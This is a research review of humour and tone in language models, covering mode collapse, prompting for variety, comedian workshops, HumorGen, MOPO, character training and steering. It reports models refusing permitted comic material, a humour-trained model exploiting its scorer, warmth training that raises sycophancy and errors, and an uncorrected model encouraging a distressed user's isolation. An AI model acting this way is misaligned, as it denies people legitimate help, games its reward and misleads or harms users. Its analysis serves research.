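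Zhang and colleagues estimated α = 0.57 from the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For a joke of 20 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the per-token measure corresponds to only about 0.03 on the whole-reply measure. With β = 0.1, putting 0.57 straight into the formula would raise the scarecrow joke's share from 60% to 99%. The converted value raises it only to about 66%, if a point of helpfulness is worth a point of reward. Typicality bias alone may therefore be too weak to produce the repetition that users see.

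Errors in the reward model could also make jokes more uniform. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies and found that reward models tracked people's ratings less closely among replies of similar quality, as several equally good jokes would be. When β is small, as in the earlier near-tie between two jokes, a tiny accidental difference in reward can make the trained model favour one joke even though raters don't prefer it.

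Models also lose variety before preference training begins. Zhang and colleagues scored the variety of poems written by Tulu 3, an openly documented family of models, at successive stages of training. The base model scored 45.4%. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches the model to imitate example answers, lowered the score to 20.8%, and preference training by DPO lowered it to 10.8%. Bias in preference data can explain only the second drop.

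### Asking for five jokes instead of one

Much of the lost variety comes back if the user asks differently. In an illustration from *Verbalized Sampling*, five separate requests for a joke about coffee all produce the same joke, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. A single request for five jokes with their probabilities produces five different ones.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the most typical answer depends on the request. For a request for one joke, it is the most typical joke. When a user asks for several jokes with their probabilities, the most typical answer is a varied set, and they argue that the model then reproduces something like the range it learned in pretraining.

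They tried this on 100 joke topics from a Reddit forum for dad jokes, collecting 30 jokes per topic with each method. The automatic score below is 100% minus the average similarity of the jokes. In a separate test, people rated pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Request | Automatic variety score | Human rating of variety |
|---|---|---|
| One joke at a time | 30.0% | 1.83 |
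| A list of five jokes | 58.8% | 2.93 |
| Five jokes with probabilities | 62.5% | 3.01 |

Asking for a plain list achieved about nine tenths of the improvement on both measures. Asking for probabilities too, the new part of the method, added little for jokes but helped more with poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the method did about as well as asking a model for all the answers it could give, and sometimes worse. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 92.8% of the possible answers with a plain request and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities.

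Schaeffer and colleagues also reworded the prompt by telling models that they were poets known for startling imagery. This reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the metaphors that a labelling model could classify. The number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise, and nobody judged whether the metaphors were better. The five coffee jokes likewise differ from one another, but a variety score doesn't measure whether any of them is new or funny.

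### A formal style that is hard to shake off

General training also narrows how models write outside jokes. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, ranging from podcasts and television scripts to academic papers. They asked the models for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. They compared these continuations with what the human authors wrote next, using 66 features of grammar and rhetoric that the linguist Douglas Biber had compiled.

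Two of the models were base versions of Llama 3, trained only to continue text. Two more were the same models after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The others were GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. The base models used most features at nearly human rates, while the four tuned models tended towards dense, noun-heavy prose. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring", 5.3 times as often as people did. It used nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", about twice as often.

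GPT-4o used the word "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" in 23% of its texts, regardless of genre. The tuned models used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

Comparing two versions of Llama isolates the effect of tuning better than comparing different companies' models. However, the task favoured the base versions, because base models are trained to continue text. Tuning also combines imitation of examples with training on preferences, and the study doesn't show which of them led the tuned versions to use the word "tapestry" so often.

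Later studies of other models suggest the same. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays that people wrote with a model had half as many pronouns as those they wrote alone, and more nouns and adjectives. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* found that newer, instruction-tuned models wrote news with less varied vocabulary and syntax than older, untuned models did, although newspaper English had barely changed. Because the tuned models were also the newer ones, the comparison can't separate the effect of tuning from that of age.

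This style works poorly in comedy as well as in casual conversation. A self-deprecating story needs an "I", and abstract nouns delay the punchline.

### Twenty comedians try the tools

Professional comedians had noticed the flatness by 2023. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues ran three-hour workshops with 20 comedians who already used AI in their work. Ten took part at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023, and the other ten joined online later.

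The comedians first spent about 45 minutes writing with a model, aiming for material they would be comfortable presenting. The Edinburgh group used ChatGPT-3.5, and the others chose their own tools, which were versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. The comedians then filled in questionnaires, including a standard index of how well a tool supports creative work, and finished with an hour of group discussion.

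The tools averaged 54.6 on the index, where 50 is mediocre and 90 excellent. Most of the comedians enjoyed the session, but most weren't proud of the material it produced. They found the models useful for a quick first draft or the structure of a scene, but usually had to write the punchline themselves. Six called the output bland or generic, and one participant compared it to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". Further prompting rarely helped.

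The comedians' more serious complaint was that the tools would help with some people's jokes and not others'. One comedian asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and got a statement about fostering a respectful and inclusive environment. Another had no trouble getting a monologue from a white man's perspective. A writer of dark material reported that the model treated it as a sign of suicidal intent and stopped helping. Another couldn't use the term "white supremacy" and had to work around it. Participants argued that filters meant to protect minorities were erasing minority perspectives, and some called this censorship. When the models did write about other cultures, they made only shallow changes. One participant switched to Indian languages and still got characters called Maria, Evan and Lexi.

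Mirowski and colleagues trace the problem to the attempt to give one model values that suit everybody. They propose community-based alignment, in which a community of comedians and their audiences agrees on its values and norms of language before anyone trains or adapts a model for it. A simpler version would train the model only on text and feedback from the community's members. The community would also need control of its data and a way to hold people accountable if the model did harm.

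This fits the evidence on divided audiences better than pooling everyone's choices does, and the *New Yorker* caption study shows that a model can learn to predict one audience's ranking. But a community can be as divided as the public, as the oogiri voters were over self-deprecation. Mirowski and colleagues themselves also point out that a comedian can use a reclaimed slur as a member of the group and answer to the audience for it, while a model belongs to no group, so people may reject the same words from it.

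The workshops are better evidence of what frustrated these comedians than of how common the problems were. The researchers went in expecting complaints about stereotypes, blandness, censorship and missing context, and raised these topics in the discussions. But they recruited people who already used AI, who were probably more favourable to it than most comedians. The tools have changed a great deal since, and nobody appears to have repeated the workshops with current models.

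### Whether RLHF took away models' humour

People who remember the early base models sometimes claim that they were funny and that RLHF trained the humour out of them. The Tulu and Llama comparisons make this plausible, since the untuned models were more varied or more human in style, but these studies scored poems and grammar rather than humour. A base model could easily produce a wider range of jokes and a larger share of bad ones. RLHF may also be the wrong stage to blame, or at least not the only one, since Tulu's poems had lost half their variety before preference training began.

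Weak prompts explain a good deal of the repetition. If asking for a list nearly doubles the variety of a trained model's jokes, training must have made the other jokes unlikely as a first answer rather than erased them. This is still a problem, because most people who want a joke ask for only one. Better prompts improve quality less than they improve variety. In the MWAHAHA contest, most of the elaborate systems barely improved on a strong model with a simple prompt.

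Safety filtering plausibly explains the refused monologue and the shortage of jokes about politics and identity, but it can't explain why ChatGPT told the scarecrow joke 140 times, since thousands of other harmless jokes would have passed the same filter.

The remaining explanation is that comedy is difficult, with or without RLHF. When people rated stories by 12 models and by human writers for *A Confederacy of Models* (2023), humour was the models' weakest quality, and the human writers also scored lower on it than on most others. *Getting Serious about Humor* (2024) found that models were better at removing the joke from a text than at writing one. It suggests this is because models favour probable text, as Loakman and colleagues also argue. That tendency would affect base models too. Models also process text in chunks that don't correspond to sounds, so a known pun is more likely to work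 than a new one, and ChatGPT's top 25 jokes all relied on wordplay.

RLHF is therefore probably one cause of the sameness of models' jokes, but much less a cause of any lack of skill. To measure its effect, researchers could train three versions of one base model, using SFT alone, SFT with ordinary preference training, and SFT with preference pairs matched for familiarity. They would have each version write jokes on the same topics, along with the base model prompted with a few example jokes, and then have one audience rate all the jokes without knowing their source. They should report the rating of the best of 50 jokes as well as the average, because a version that repeats the scarecrow joke 50 times could have a respectable average without ever producing a better joke.

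## Training and prompting models to be funnier

A developer who finds a model's jokes stale can train it on better jokes, change what the training rewards, or write better instructions. *HumorGen*, by Edward Ajayi and Prasenjit Mitra of Carnegie Mellon University Africa, is useful for comparing training methods because it trains one small model in several ways on jokes from the same pool.

### Six personas and a Llama judge

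Ajayi and Mitra wanted a varied pool of jokes to avoid mode collapse. They had two larger models, Kimi-K2 and Qwen 2.5-32B, answer 1,200 prompts from the MWAHAHA contest in six comic personas. The Neurotic worries about tiny details, the Cynic attacks hypocrisy, the Observer notices everyday absurdities, the Wordsmith makes puns, the Optimist finds a silly bright side, and the Absurdist is surreal. Each persona produced four jokes per prompt, for a total of about 28,800.

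Another model, Llama 3.3-70B, then picked the funnier joke from pairs written for the same prompt. Ajayi and Mitra turned the results into chess-style Elo ratings. For a headline about the actor Denzel Washington no longer watching films, the top-rated joke had him whispering plot spoilers to his Oscar. An 85-word ramble that ends with the narrator thinking of becoming a mime came second. A 17-word joke about even Washington being tired of seeing himself on a screen came 23rd out of 24.

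Neurotic jokes won 63% of their matches and Wordsmith jokes 35%. The Japanese oogiri voters, by contrast, mildly liked wordplay and were divided over self-deprecation, which Neurotic jokes depend on.

The ratings may also be less precise than they look. Ajayi and Mitra describe a complete tournament, in which each joke would be matched against the other 23. But in the Washington example, the top three jokes are all rated about 1053 and the bottom three about 947, with fourth place at 1019 and 21st at 981. Ratings spaced this evenly would be surprising after 23 matches per joke, but are about what three matches per joke would produce. If there were only three, luck decided many of the middle places.

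For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the researchers kept the ten highest-rated jokes for each prompt and trained Qwen 2.5-7B to imitate these 12,000 jokes. Neurotic jokes made up 24% of this set and Wordsmith jokes 9%, so the small model learned the judge's preferences as well as how to write jokes. The fine-tuning took about seven minutes, while ranking the candidate jokes had taken about 132 node-hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

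### What preference training added

Ajayi and Mitra next tried to improve the SFT model in two ways. For DPO, they paired jokes from each prompt's top five with jokes from its bottom five, which gave 6,000 pairs.

The other method adapts group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In ordinary GRPO, the model writes a group of answers during training, and each answer earns a reward according to how far it beats the group's average. This would have meant running the judge throughout training, so Ajayi and Mitra reused the 24 existing jokes and their ratings. They call this offline version O-GRPO:

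A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

w_i = exp(A_i) / (sum of exp(A_j) over all 24 jokes)

Here r_i is a joke's rating, and w_i is its weight as the model learns to imitate the whole group.

To test the results, they assembled 400 prompts of eight kinds, including "My printer hates me" and "A vampire is working in HR", and had the Llama judge compare jokes by 15 models. Qwen 2.5-72B then judged the same contest. The table gives some of the ratings.

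| Model | Llama judge | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1336 | 1268 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1260 | 1228 |
| HumorGen, SFT | 1128 | 1132 |
| HumorGen, SFT then DPO | 1124 | 1138 |
| HumorGen, SFT then O-GRPO | 1071 | 1080 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1059 | 1035 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1048 | 1056 |
| Qwen3-32B | 990 | 1001 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B before training | 643 | 703 |

The SFT model's 485-point lead over the original model means that the Llama judge would prefer the SFT model's joke about 94% of the time. The SFT model also beat models with 32 billion and 120 billion parameters. Its lead over Gemini is less certain, because the Llama judge put Gemini about 107 points ahead on a smaller test with 50 news headlines. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

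DPO produced no measurable improvement over SFT. It scored 4 points lower than SFT with one judge and 6 points higher with the other, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Ajayi and Mitra conclude that preference training adds little once the SFT data is varied and well chosen.

Their training records suggest a less general explanation. The trained model and the reference model are normally identical when DPO starts, so each joke in a pair has a 50% chance of being the preferred one. The loss, which is the average of −log(probability given to the preferred joke), is then log 2, or 0.693. During this run it fell to 0.512 on the training pairs but never went below 0.742 on held-out pairs. If the reference was the SFT model, as is usual, the model fitted the training pairs but became no better at predicting which joke was preferred in new ones. The pairs also came from the same ranking that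 had already selected the SFT data, so they contained little new information. DPO might do better with human choices, although the 2024 study of *New Yorker* captions also reported clear limitations with it.

O-GRPO made the model worse. Ajayi and Mitra think this happened because negative values of A made the training suppress weak jokes instead of reinforcing strong ones. But exp(A) is always positive, so the formula never suppresses a joke. It makes the model imitate even the worst jokes a little, including the 14 per prompt that SFT had left out. This explanation fits a follow-up experiment better than theirs does. When they replaced the ratings with evenly spaced ranks, the worse half of the jokes received about 26% of the total weight, compared with perhaps 15% before, and the model's rating on the headline test fell by another 138 points.

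Two other experiments also failed. Training the model to write out its comic reasoning before the joke usually lowered its rating, apparently because the model then explained its jokes instead of telling them. Fine-tuning the SFT model on 998 jokes by the stand-up comedian Shaun Eli reduced its rating from 1084 to 653. Ajayi and Mitra think that stand-up depends on live delivery. The jokes' age may also matter, since they came from a web page called "Expired comedy (topical humor)". Eli's own jokes weren't entered in the contest, so the experiment can't show whether the training failed or the judge scores his style poorly.

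### One judge for the labels and the test

The Llama judge selected the jokes used for training and also rated the trained model's humour. A model trained this way should score well with that judge even if people find its jokes no funnier than before.

A simple model gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose the judge's scores and people's scores for a set of jokes both follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ. If selecting jokes raises their average by one standard deviation on the judge's scale, it raises their average on people's scale by only ρ standard deviations. The judge and people will agree about a random pair with probability

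1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

To check the judge against people, Ajayi and Mitra had three graduate students in computer science or AI each vote on 60 pairs of jokes. The judge agreed with the majority on 58.3% of the pairs, which implies a ρ of about 0.26 in the simple model. The judge's top ten of 24 jokes would then average only about 0.24 standard deviations above the mean on people's scale, compared with about 0.9 on the judge's own.

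Even that estimate may be too high. Agreement on 58.3% means 35 pairs out of 60, and a judge that tossed a coin would do at least as well about one time in eight. *HumorGen* still describes the figure as "well above chance". The three students were unanimous on 31.7% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected by chance. On average, two students therefore chose the same joke only about 54% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the moderate agreement that Ajayi and Mitra also report, 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance.

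Many of the pairs were difficult to judge because both jokes were good. But the check included only five pairs comparing SFT with DPO and five comparing SFT with the original model. The findings that SFT produced a large gain and DPO produced none therefore both depend on AI judges.

The second judge's agreement with Llama is weaker evidence than it seems. It ranked the 15 models much as Llama did (rank correlation 0.87) and took no part in choosing the training data, but it belongs to the same Qwen family as the trained model and one of the two models that wrote the jokes. Language models also share tastes in humour, as the oogiri and card-game studies found, so two of them can agree on a ranking that a human audience would reject.

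### A minimum standard for the other goals

*HumorGen* trained for funniness alone. The persona prompts banned slurs and jokes at the expense of vulnerable groups, but given a headline about Ethiopian police stations without officers, the SFT model joked about Ethiopians' hygiene. An assistant also has to be useful and harmless, so its developer needs a way to reward several qualities together.

The usual method is to add up the separate scores with fixed weights. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, object that people can't easily say what weights they want, or what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean in practice. Their method, MOPO, pursues one main goal and sets a minimum for each of the others:

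maximise the average of p(y) − τ · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

while keeping the average of q_k(y) at or above b_k for every other goal k

Here p(y) is the probability that reply y beats a comparison reply on the main goal, and q_k(y) is the same probability for another goal. The number τ does the job that β did earlier. The solution has a familiar form:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( [ p(y) + Σ λ_k q_k(y) ] / τ )

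This is still a weighted sum, but the training procedure finds the weights λ_k. It raises a goal's weight when the model scores below the minimum for that goal and lowers the weight when the model scores above it.

In an example with invented numbers, the reference model is equally likely to give a plain reply, a mild joke or a cruel joke. Humour is the main goal, τ is 0.1, and harmlessness must average at least 0.5.

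| Reply | Wins on humour | Wins on harmlessness | Share with no minimum | Share with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reply | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2% | 3% |
| Mild joke | 0.6 | 0.6 | 12% | 77% |
| Cruel joke | 0.8 | 0.1 | 88% | 20% |

With no minimum on harmlessness, the model nearly always tells the cruel joke, and harmlessness averages 0.16. A weight of about 0.67 on harmlessness is enough to meet the minimum and makes the mild joke the usual reply. But the model still tells the cruel joke one time in five, because the minimum applies only to the average. The average also covers all conversations, so harmless answers about cooking can offset a pun sent to a mourner. A developer who wants to rule out the worst jokes also needs a limit on individual replies.

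In practice, Agnihotri and colleagues reset the minimum every 500 training steps to 99.95% of the level an earlier version of the model reached. The minimum therefore guards against the model getting worse rather than enforcing a chosen safety standard, and the protection it gives depends on where the model started. They also apply the minimum to a deliberately pessimistic estimate of each q_k, because limited data can make a model look more harmless than it is.

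### What the humour score rewards

Agnihotri and colleagues tested MOPO on requests for help, some of them sensitive, and scored the replies for helpfulness, humour and harmlessness with three existing reward models. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B. A score of 0 is the average for the dataset, and 1 is one standard deviation above it. PARM is a competing method that trains a single model to follow whatever weights a user supplies.

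| Training | Helpful | Humour | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness alone | 0.69 | −0.33 | −0.18 |
| Humour alone | −0.80 | 0.50 | −0.39 |
| Harmlessness alone | −0.80 | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| PARM | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MOPO | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

Rewarding only helpfulness, harmlessness or humour always made the other two worse. MOPO kept all three above average, but its humour score was less than half of what training for humour alone achieved. It beat PARM on helpfulness and humour but lost on harmlessness. The pattern was similar for four other base models. On the smallest, PARM beat this version of MOPO on all three scores, although another version beat PARM.

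The humour score is too doubtful to show that a funny assistant has to be less helpful and more harmful. It comes from a publicly available model called "humor-no-humor", whose name suggests a classifier that separates humorous text from other text. Such a classifier can recognise a joke without being able to tell a good one from a bad one. HaHackathon's competitors had already shown that detecting humour is comparatively easy.

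An example from the paper adds to the doubt. Asked what two-factor authentication is and how it helps people stay safe online, the model trained for humour alone replied, "What do you mean by two factor authentication?" The reply contains no joke and doesn't answer the question. If replies like this earn high humour scores, training has exploited a weakness in the scorer, and the model's poor helpfulness results from bad measurement. The MOPO model compared the second factor to a secret knock that a pizza driver needs as well as the address. Its reply isn't very funny, but it answers the question and is at least playful.

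The reward models that steered the single-goal versions also scored them, so these results are circular in the same way as *HumorGen*'s. The average humour score also rewards joking in every conversation, but most people who ask about online security probably don't want their assistant to maximise humour.

### Captions for one audience

Kim and Chilton's *HumorSkills* focuses more on the steps a model follows before it writes. It targets a single audience, Generation Z members who like funny Instagram captions, and people from that audience rated the results.

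In their system, GPT-4o first describes a picture in detail and looks for comic angles, then connects the picture to conflicts that young people know from work, school or dating. A second model writes 15 captions about the picture itself and 15 that use one of these conflicts, and a third picks the best five. For a picture of someone hosing down a demolition site, one caption was "Me mopping up my last relationship".

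Kim and Chilton also fine-tuned two of the system's models: the one that writes captions, an older GPT-3.5 trained on 80 popular Instagram captions, and the one that ranks them. They had to use GPT-3.5 because OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4o rejected the Instagram captions as sensitive content, even though Instagram allowed them.

In the main study, 32 people rated captions from 1 (not funny) to 5 (very funny) without knowing their source. For each picture, they saw five captions from HumorSkills, five from GPT-4o with a simple prompt, and the five most popular comments from Instagram. Two smaller studies used ordinary photographs and museum art, without human captions.

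| Pictures | Raters | GPT-4o | HumorSkills | Top Instagram comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 32 | 2.06 | 2.27 | 2.35 |
| Ordinary photographs | 21 | 1.90 | 2.19 | – |
| Museum art | 17 | 2.00 | 2.18 | – |

HumorSkills beat GPT-4o in all three studies and closed about three quarters of the gap between GPT-4o and the popular human captions. Kim and Chilton say its captions are as funny as the human ones, because the remaining difference of 0.08 points narrowly missed statistical significance. But their data are also compatible with a human lead of up to 0.16 points, so "nearly as funny" would be safer. Even the human captions averaged well below 3, the rating for "somewhat funny".

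Raters differed from one another far more than the systems did. For ordinary photographs, the standard deviation between raters was about 1.1 points, nearly four times the gain from using HumorSkills. The highest-rated caption in the main study depended on slang and a reference to the video game *Minecraft*, so it would mean little to many older readers.

These studies don't show which step made the captions funnier. HumorSkills selected its five captions from 30 candidates, while GPT-4o apparently wrote only five and submitted them all. Some of the improvement could come from selection alone, and more could come from the slang learned from 80 captions. Kim and Chilton accept that a more elaborate prompt might close some of the gap. A fairer baseline would have GPT-4o write 30 captions from a plain prompt and use the same ranking model to choose five. GPT-4o is also several generations old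 now, and the MWAHAHA results suggest that elaborate methods add less to a stronger model.

### A comedian that jokes about being a machine

In *Not Human, Funnier*, Huang, Wang and LC (2026) built an AI comedian for online shows that jokes about being a machine. The idea came from human comedians, who often joke about their own ethnicity, gender or community. An audience of 32 people found this comedian funnier than a basic GPT one.

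A ZDNet Korea article labelled as produced with AI tools describes the design in more detail. The researchers interviewed five comedians and analysed 50 stand-up videos, in which irony was the most common technique, followed by exaggeration and absurdity. They turned these findings into a prompt that asks for a build-up, a pivot and a punchline within 45 seconds. The prompt favours jokes at the comedian's own expense, allows satire of powerful people and companies, and bans jokes about vulnerable groups. In one routine, the AI complains that three robot vacuum cleaners have rejected it.

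The basic version had only an instruction to host a talk show and tell jokes. Each show lasted about seven to 12 minutes, and people typed H for laughter or A for applause as they watched. They rated the machine comedian significantly higher than the basic version for material, performance and overall humour, and found it warmer. Some said the basic version's jokes about subjects such as supermarket shopping were old.

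The two comedians differed in several ways besides the machine identity credited in the title. The machine comedian paused for four seconds after each punchline, whereas the basic version kept talking, and people complained that its next joke began before they had taken in the last. The basic version also received no advice about structure or technique. To isolate the effect of identity, the researchers would need a third comedian with the machine comedian's pauses and structure but ordinary subjects. A separate study supports the importance of delivery. Kim and Chilton report that Winters and Van der Stockt (2025) found improv audiences only slightly preferred comedians' own jokes to GPT-4's, but the comedians had selected and performed the model's jokes themselves.

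There is still good reason to expect machine jokes to work, because a joke needs a target that the audience is comfortable laughing at, and few people feel protective of a heartbroken chatbot. OpenAI's objection to the cosmic-ray joke, that the assistant is pretending to have feelings, also matters less at a comedy show, where the audience is unlikely to take those feelings seriously.

The approach has limits even on stage. According to ZDNet Korea, people lost patience when the comedian kept returning to how humans exploit AI, and felt that it was just complaining. The material may also get stale, since an assistant used by millions could overuse jokes about robot vacuum cleaners as quickly as ChatGPT overused its scarecrow joke.

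### A claim to have solved humour

Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic and accused the AI industry of gambling with people's lives, told *New York Magazine* that when he joined the company, its internal chat system had a channel containing a Claude "trained to solve humor". Colleagues there told him that they had succeeded, and he replied in the channel that they clearly hadn't (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Eggheads at Anthropic Said They Used Claude to "Solve" Humor*).

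This is one former employee's memory of a conversation, which he told as an example of groupthink at the company. His colleagues may have been less serious than he thought, since seriousness is easy to misjudge in a channel about jokes. The quoted account doesn't include how they trained that Claude, which jokes it told or who judged the jokes. If the people in the channel were the judges, at least one of them didn't find the jokes funny, and they were a small audience with a lot in common.

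## Training register and tone, and the side effects

People can judge a model trained to be funny by its jokes. Training for register and tone, however, changes every reply, so it may damage answers on unrelated subjects such as medicine and tax.

### Instructions, training and steering

The easiest way to change a model's tone is to tell it how to write. Developers describe the tone in a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Personality presets are ready-made descriptions that users pick from a menu. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) quotes the instructions for ChatGPT's former "Nerdy" preset, which called for a playful, wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Instructions don't alter the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so a developer can remove the tone by deleting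 the text. But the rest of the conversation also affects how the model writes, so the instructions can easily lose their effect.

Character training changes the model's weights, so the model writes in the new style without being instructed to. The developer has to retrain the model or return to an older version to remove that style.

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer, while leaving the instructions and weights unchanged. If a trait such as sarcasm corresponds to a direction in this space of numbers, a developer can push the activations in that direction while the model writes. The push can be any size, and its direct effect ends when the developer stops applying it.

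A product can combine written instructions with training. OpenAI wrote instructions for the Nerdy preset and rewarded models in training for following them. That training later affected people who had never chosen the preset.

### Eleven personas for three small models

Companies publish little about how they do character training. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built an open version and released the models and data. They trained three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to adopt each of 11 personas, including humorous, sarcastic, loving and deliberately harmful ones.

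For each persona, the researchers first wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements. The humorous persona's constitution describes an assistant that jokes about its own imperfections, teases gently and respectfully, and looks for thoughtful ways to bring levity even to "serious or complex topics". A model that learned this last trait too well might joke with someone who is grieving.

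The next step was DPO. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts in character, using the constitution. The small model answered the same prompts without it. Training treated the in-character answers as preferred and the plain ones as rejected, so no person had to compare jokes. The small model therefore learned the style of humour in GLM's answers, which may differ from what any audience would want from a humorous assistant.

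Each small model then generated more training data for itself. It answered ten prompts about its own character, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, 1,000 times each. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. The relaxed version of Llama expanded its name as "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI", and two copies of a sarcastic model had a very detailed discussion about watching paint dry. The researchers used SFT on these 12,000 transcripts to teach the model finer details of its character than the constitution included.

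To test how firmly the personas held, researchers told the models to ignore any role-play and answer in a way that felt true to their real identity. A separate classifier then predicted which of the 11 personas each answer came from. Models that had only a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering preserved the personas much better than system prompts did in Llama and Gemma, but it did badly in Qwen. Character training had the best average result.

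In another test, the original model gave a plain answer and the trained model had to continue when the user asked for more. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. After DPO alone, without the data that the models wrote about themselves, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84, so that data made the personas more persistent.

GLM also judged which of two in-character answers was more coherent. The table shows how often it chose the character-trained model.

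| Character training against | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Activation steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| DPO step alone | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

One pair of answers shows how character training differs from steering. Asked whether vaccines are mostly a way for doctors to make money, the Llama model steered towards sarcasm produced so many capital letters and very long hyphenated words that its point was lost. The character-trained model said it would put on its surprised face, then added that it didn't have one because it was a language model.

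These win rates may overstate how well character training works, because GLM also wrote the answers that the models learned to imitate. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model-based judging can be circular and suggest adding human raters.

It is also doubtful that a humorous persona should be hard to dislodge. In the tests, a model succeeds if it stays in character after an instruction to stop, but a user who is tired of the banter and asks for a straight answer would consider that a failure. The test instructions challenged the model's identity and didn't ask it to be serious, so the results don't show whether the humorous persona would stop joking on request.

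Maiya and colleagues say character training changes manner more than content. When asked where to buy steroids, the caring, casual and sarcastic versions of Llama all declined to help, though the sarcastic one suggested that the user was planning to be the next Arnold Schwarzenegger. The researchers also report almost no loss of general ability, except in the harmful persona. But in their results, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona, a drop several times the margin of error. Llama's score hardly moved and Gemma's rose slightly. They didn't run the general ability tests on the humorous persona.

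### Finding the direction of a trait

To steer a model towards a trait, a researcher first needs to find the trait's direction. The usual recipe is to collect text with the trait and text without it, run both through the model and subtract one average from the other:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

h′ = h + c · v

Here h is the model's activation at some point in its reply, and c sets the strength of the push. A negative c reduces the trait.

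Researchers differ mainly in where they get the two sets of text. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a study of a rhetorical figure that language models overuse, suggests contrasting emphatic sentences with plain paraphrases of them. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs no such pairs because it compares the average for one style with the average for contrasting styles. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues start from a plain-language description of the trait and use the activations it induces. According to Maiya and colleagues, the resulting vectors can be used to monitor a trait as well as steer it, even during fine-tuning. A developer could therefore notice a model becoming more sarcastic while it is being trained on an unrelated task.

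Subtracting averages picks up every difference between the two sets of text. If the funny replies are also shorter and more casual, the "humour" direction will make replies shorter and more casual too. *Artificial Epanorthosis* calls this risk entanglement and warns that a direction may be linked to behaviour the developer wants to keep. Directions such as humour and politeness can also interfere with each other when combined. Chen and colleagues found that scores on general tests tended to fall as they steered more strongly.

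A related method limits how far a model can drift from its usual character. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how Lu and colleagues compared a model's average activations when it answered as the default assistant with its average activations when it played many other roles. They call the direction given by the difference between the two averages the Assistant Axis. In Gemma 2 27B, roles differed mainly along a range from engineers, analysts and researchers, near the assistant, to bohemians, tricksters and bards at the far end.

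Their correction leaves the model alone as long as it stays close enough to the assistant:

h′ = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the direction scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how assistant-like the activation is, and τ is the lowest score allowed. If τ is 3 and the activation scores 5, nothing changes. If it scores 1, the formula adds 2v to raise the score to 3.

Lu and colleagues wanted to prevent serious failures like one in their simulated conversations, where a distressed user asked whether it could be just the two of them forever and the uncorrected model replied that it wanted that too. With the correction, the model said it was happy to be a companion but that isolation was unhealthy.

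The same correction might make a model less funny, because it pulls activations away from the trickster's end of the axis. Lambert reports that it reduced harmful replies with little loss of ability on general tests, but those tests don't measure wit. Lu and colleagues got the best balance with τ at the 25th percentile of the scores in their sample, so the correction would have altered about a quarter of the activations in that sample. It would be easy to compare jokes written with and without the correction.

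### Warm models and wrong answers

Qwen's drop on TruthfulQA could be specific to one small model. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effect of warmth more thoroughly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They told GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer while preserving the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: Llama 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o.

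*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how warmth was measured. A reply scores higher if GPT-2, an older model, assigns it a higher probability after "The friend said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the trained models warmer.

The researchers tested each model before and after training on four sets of questions with checkable answers. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task.

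They also asked the same questions with an added sentence in which the user expressed a feeling or a mistaken belief. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals under each condition.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
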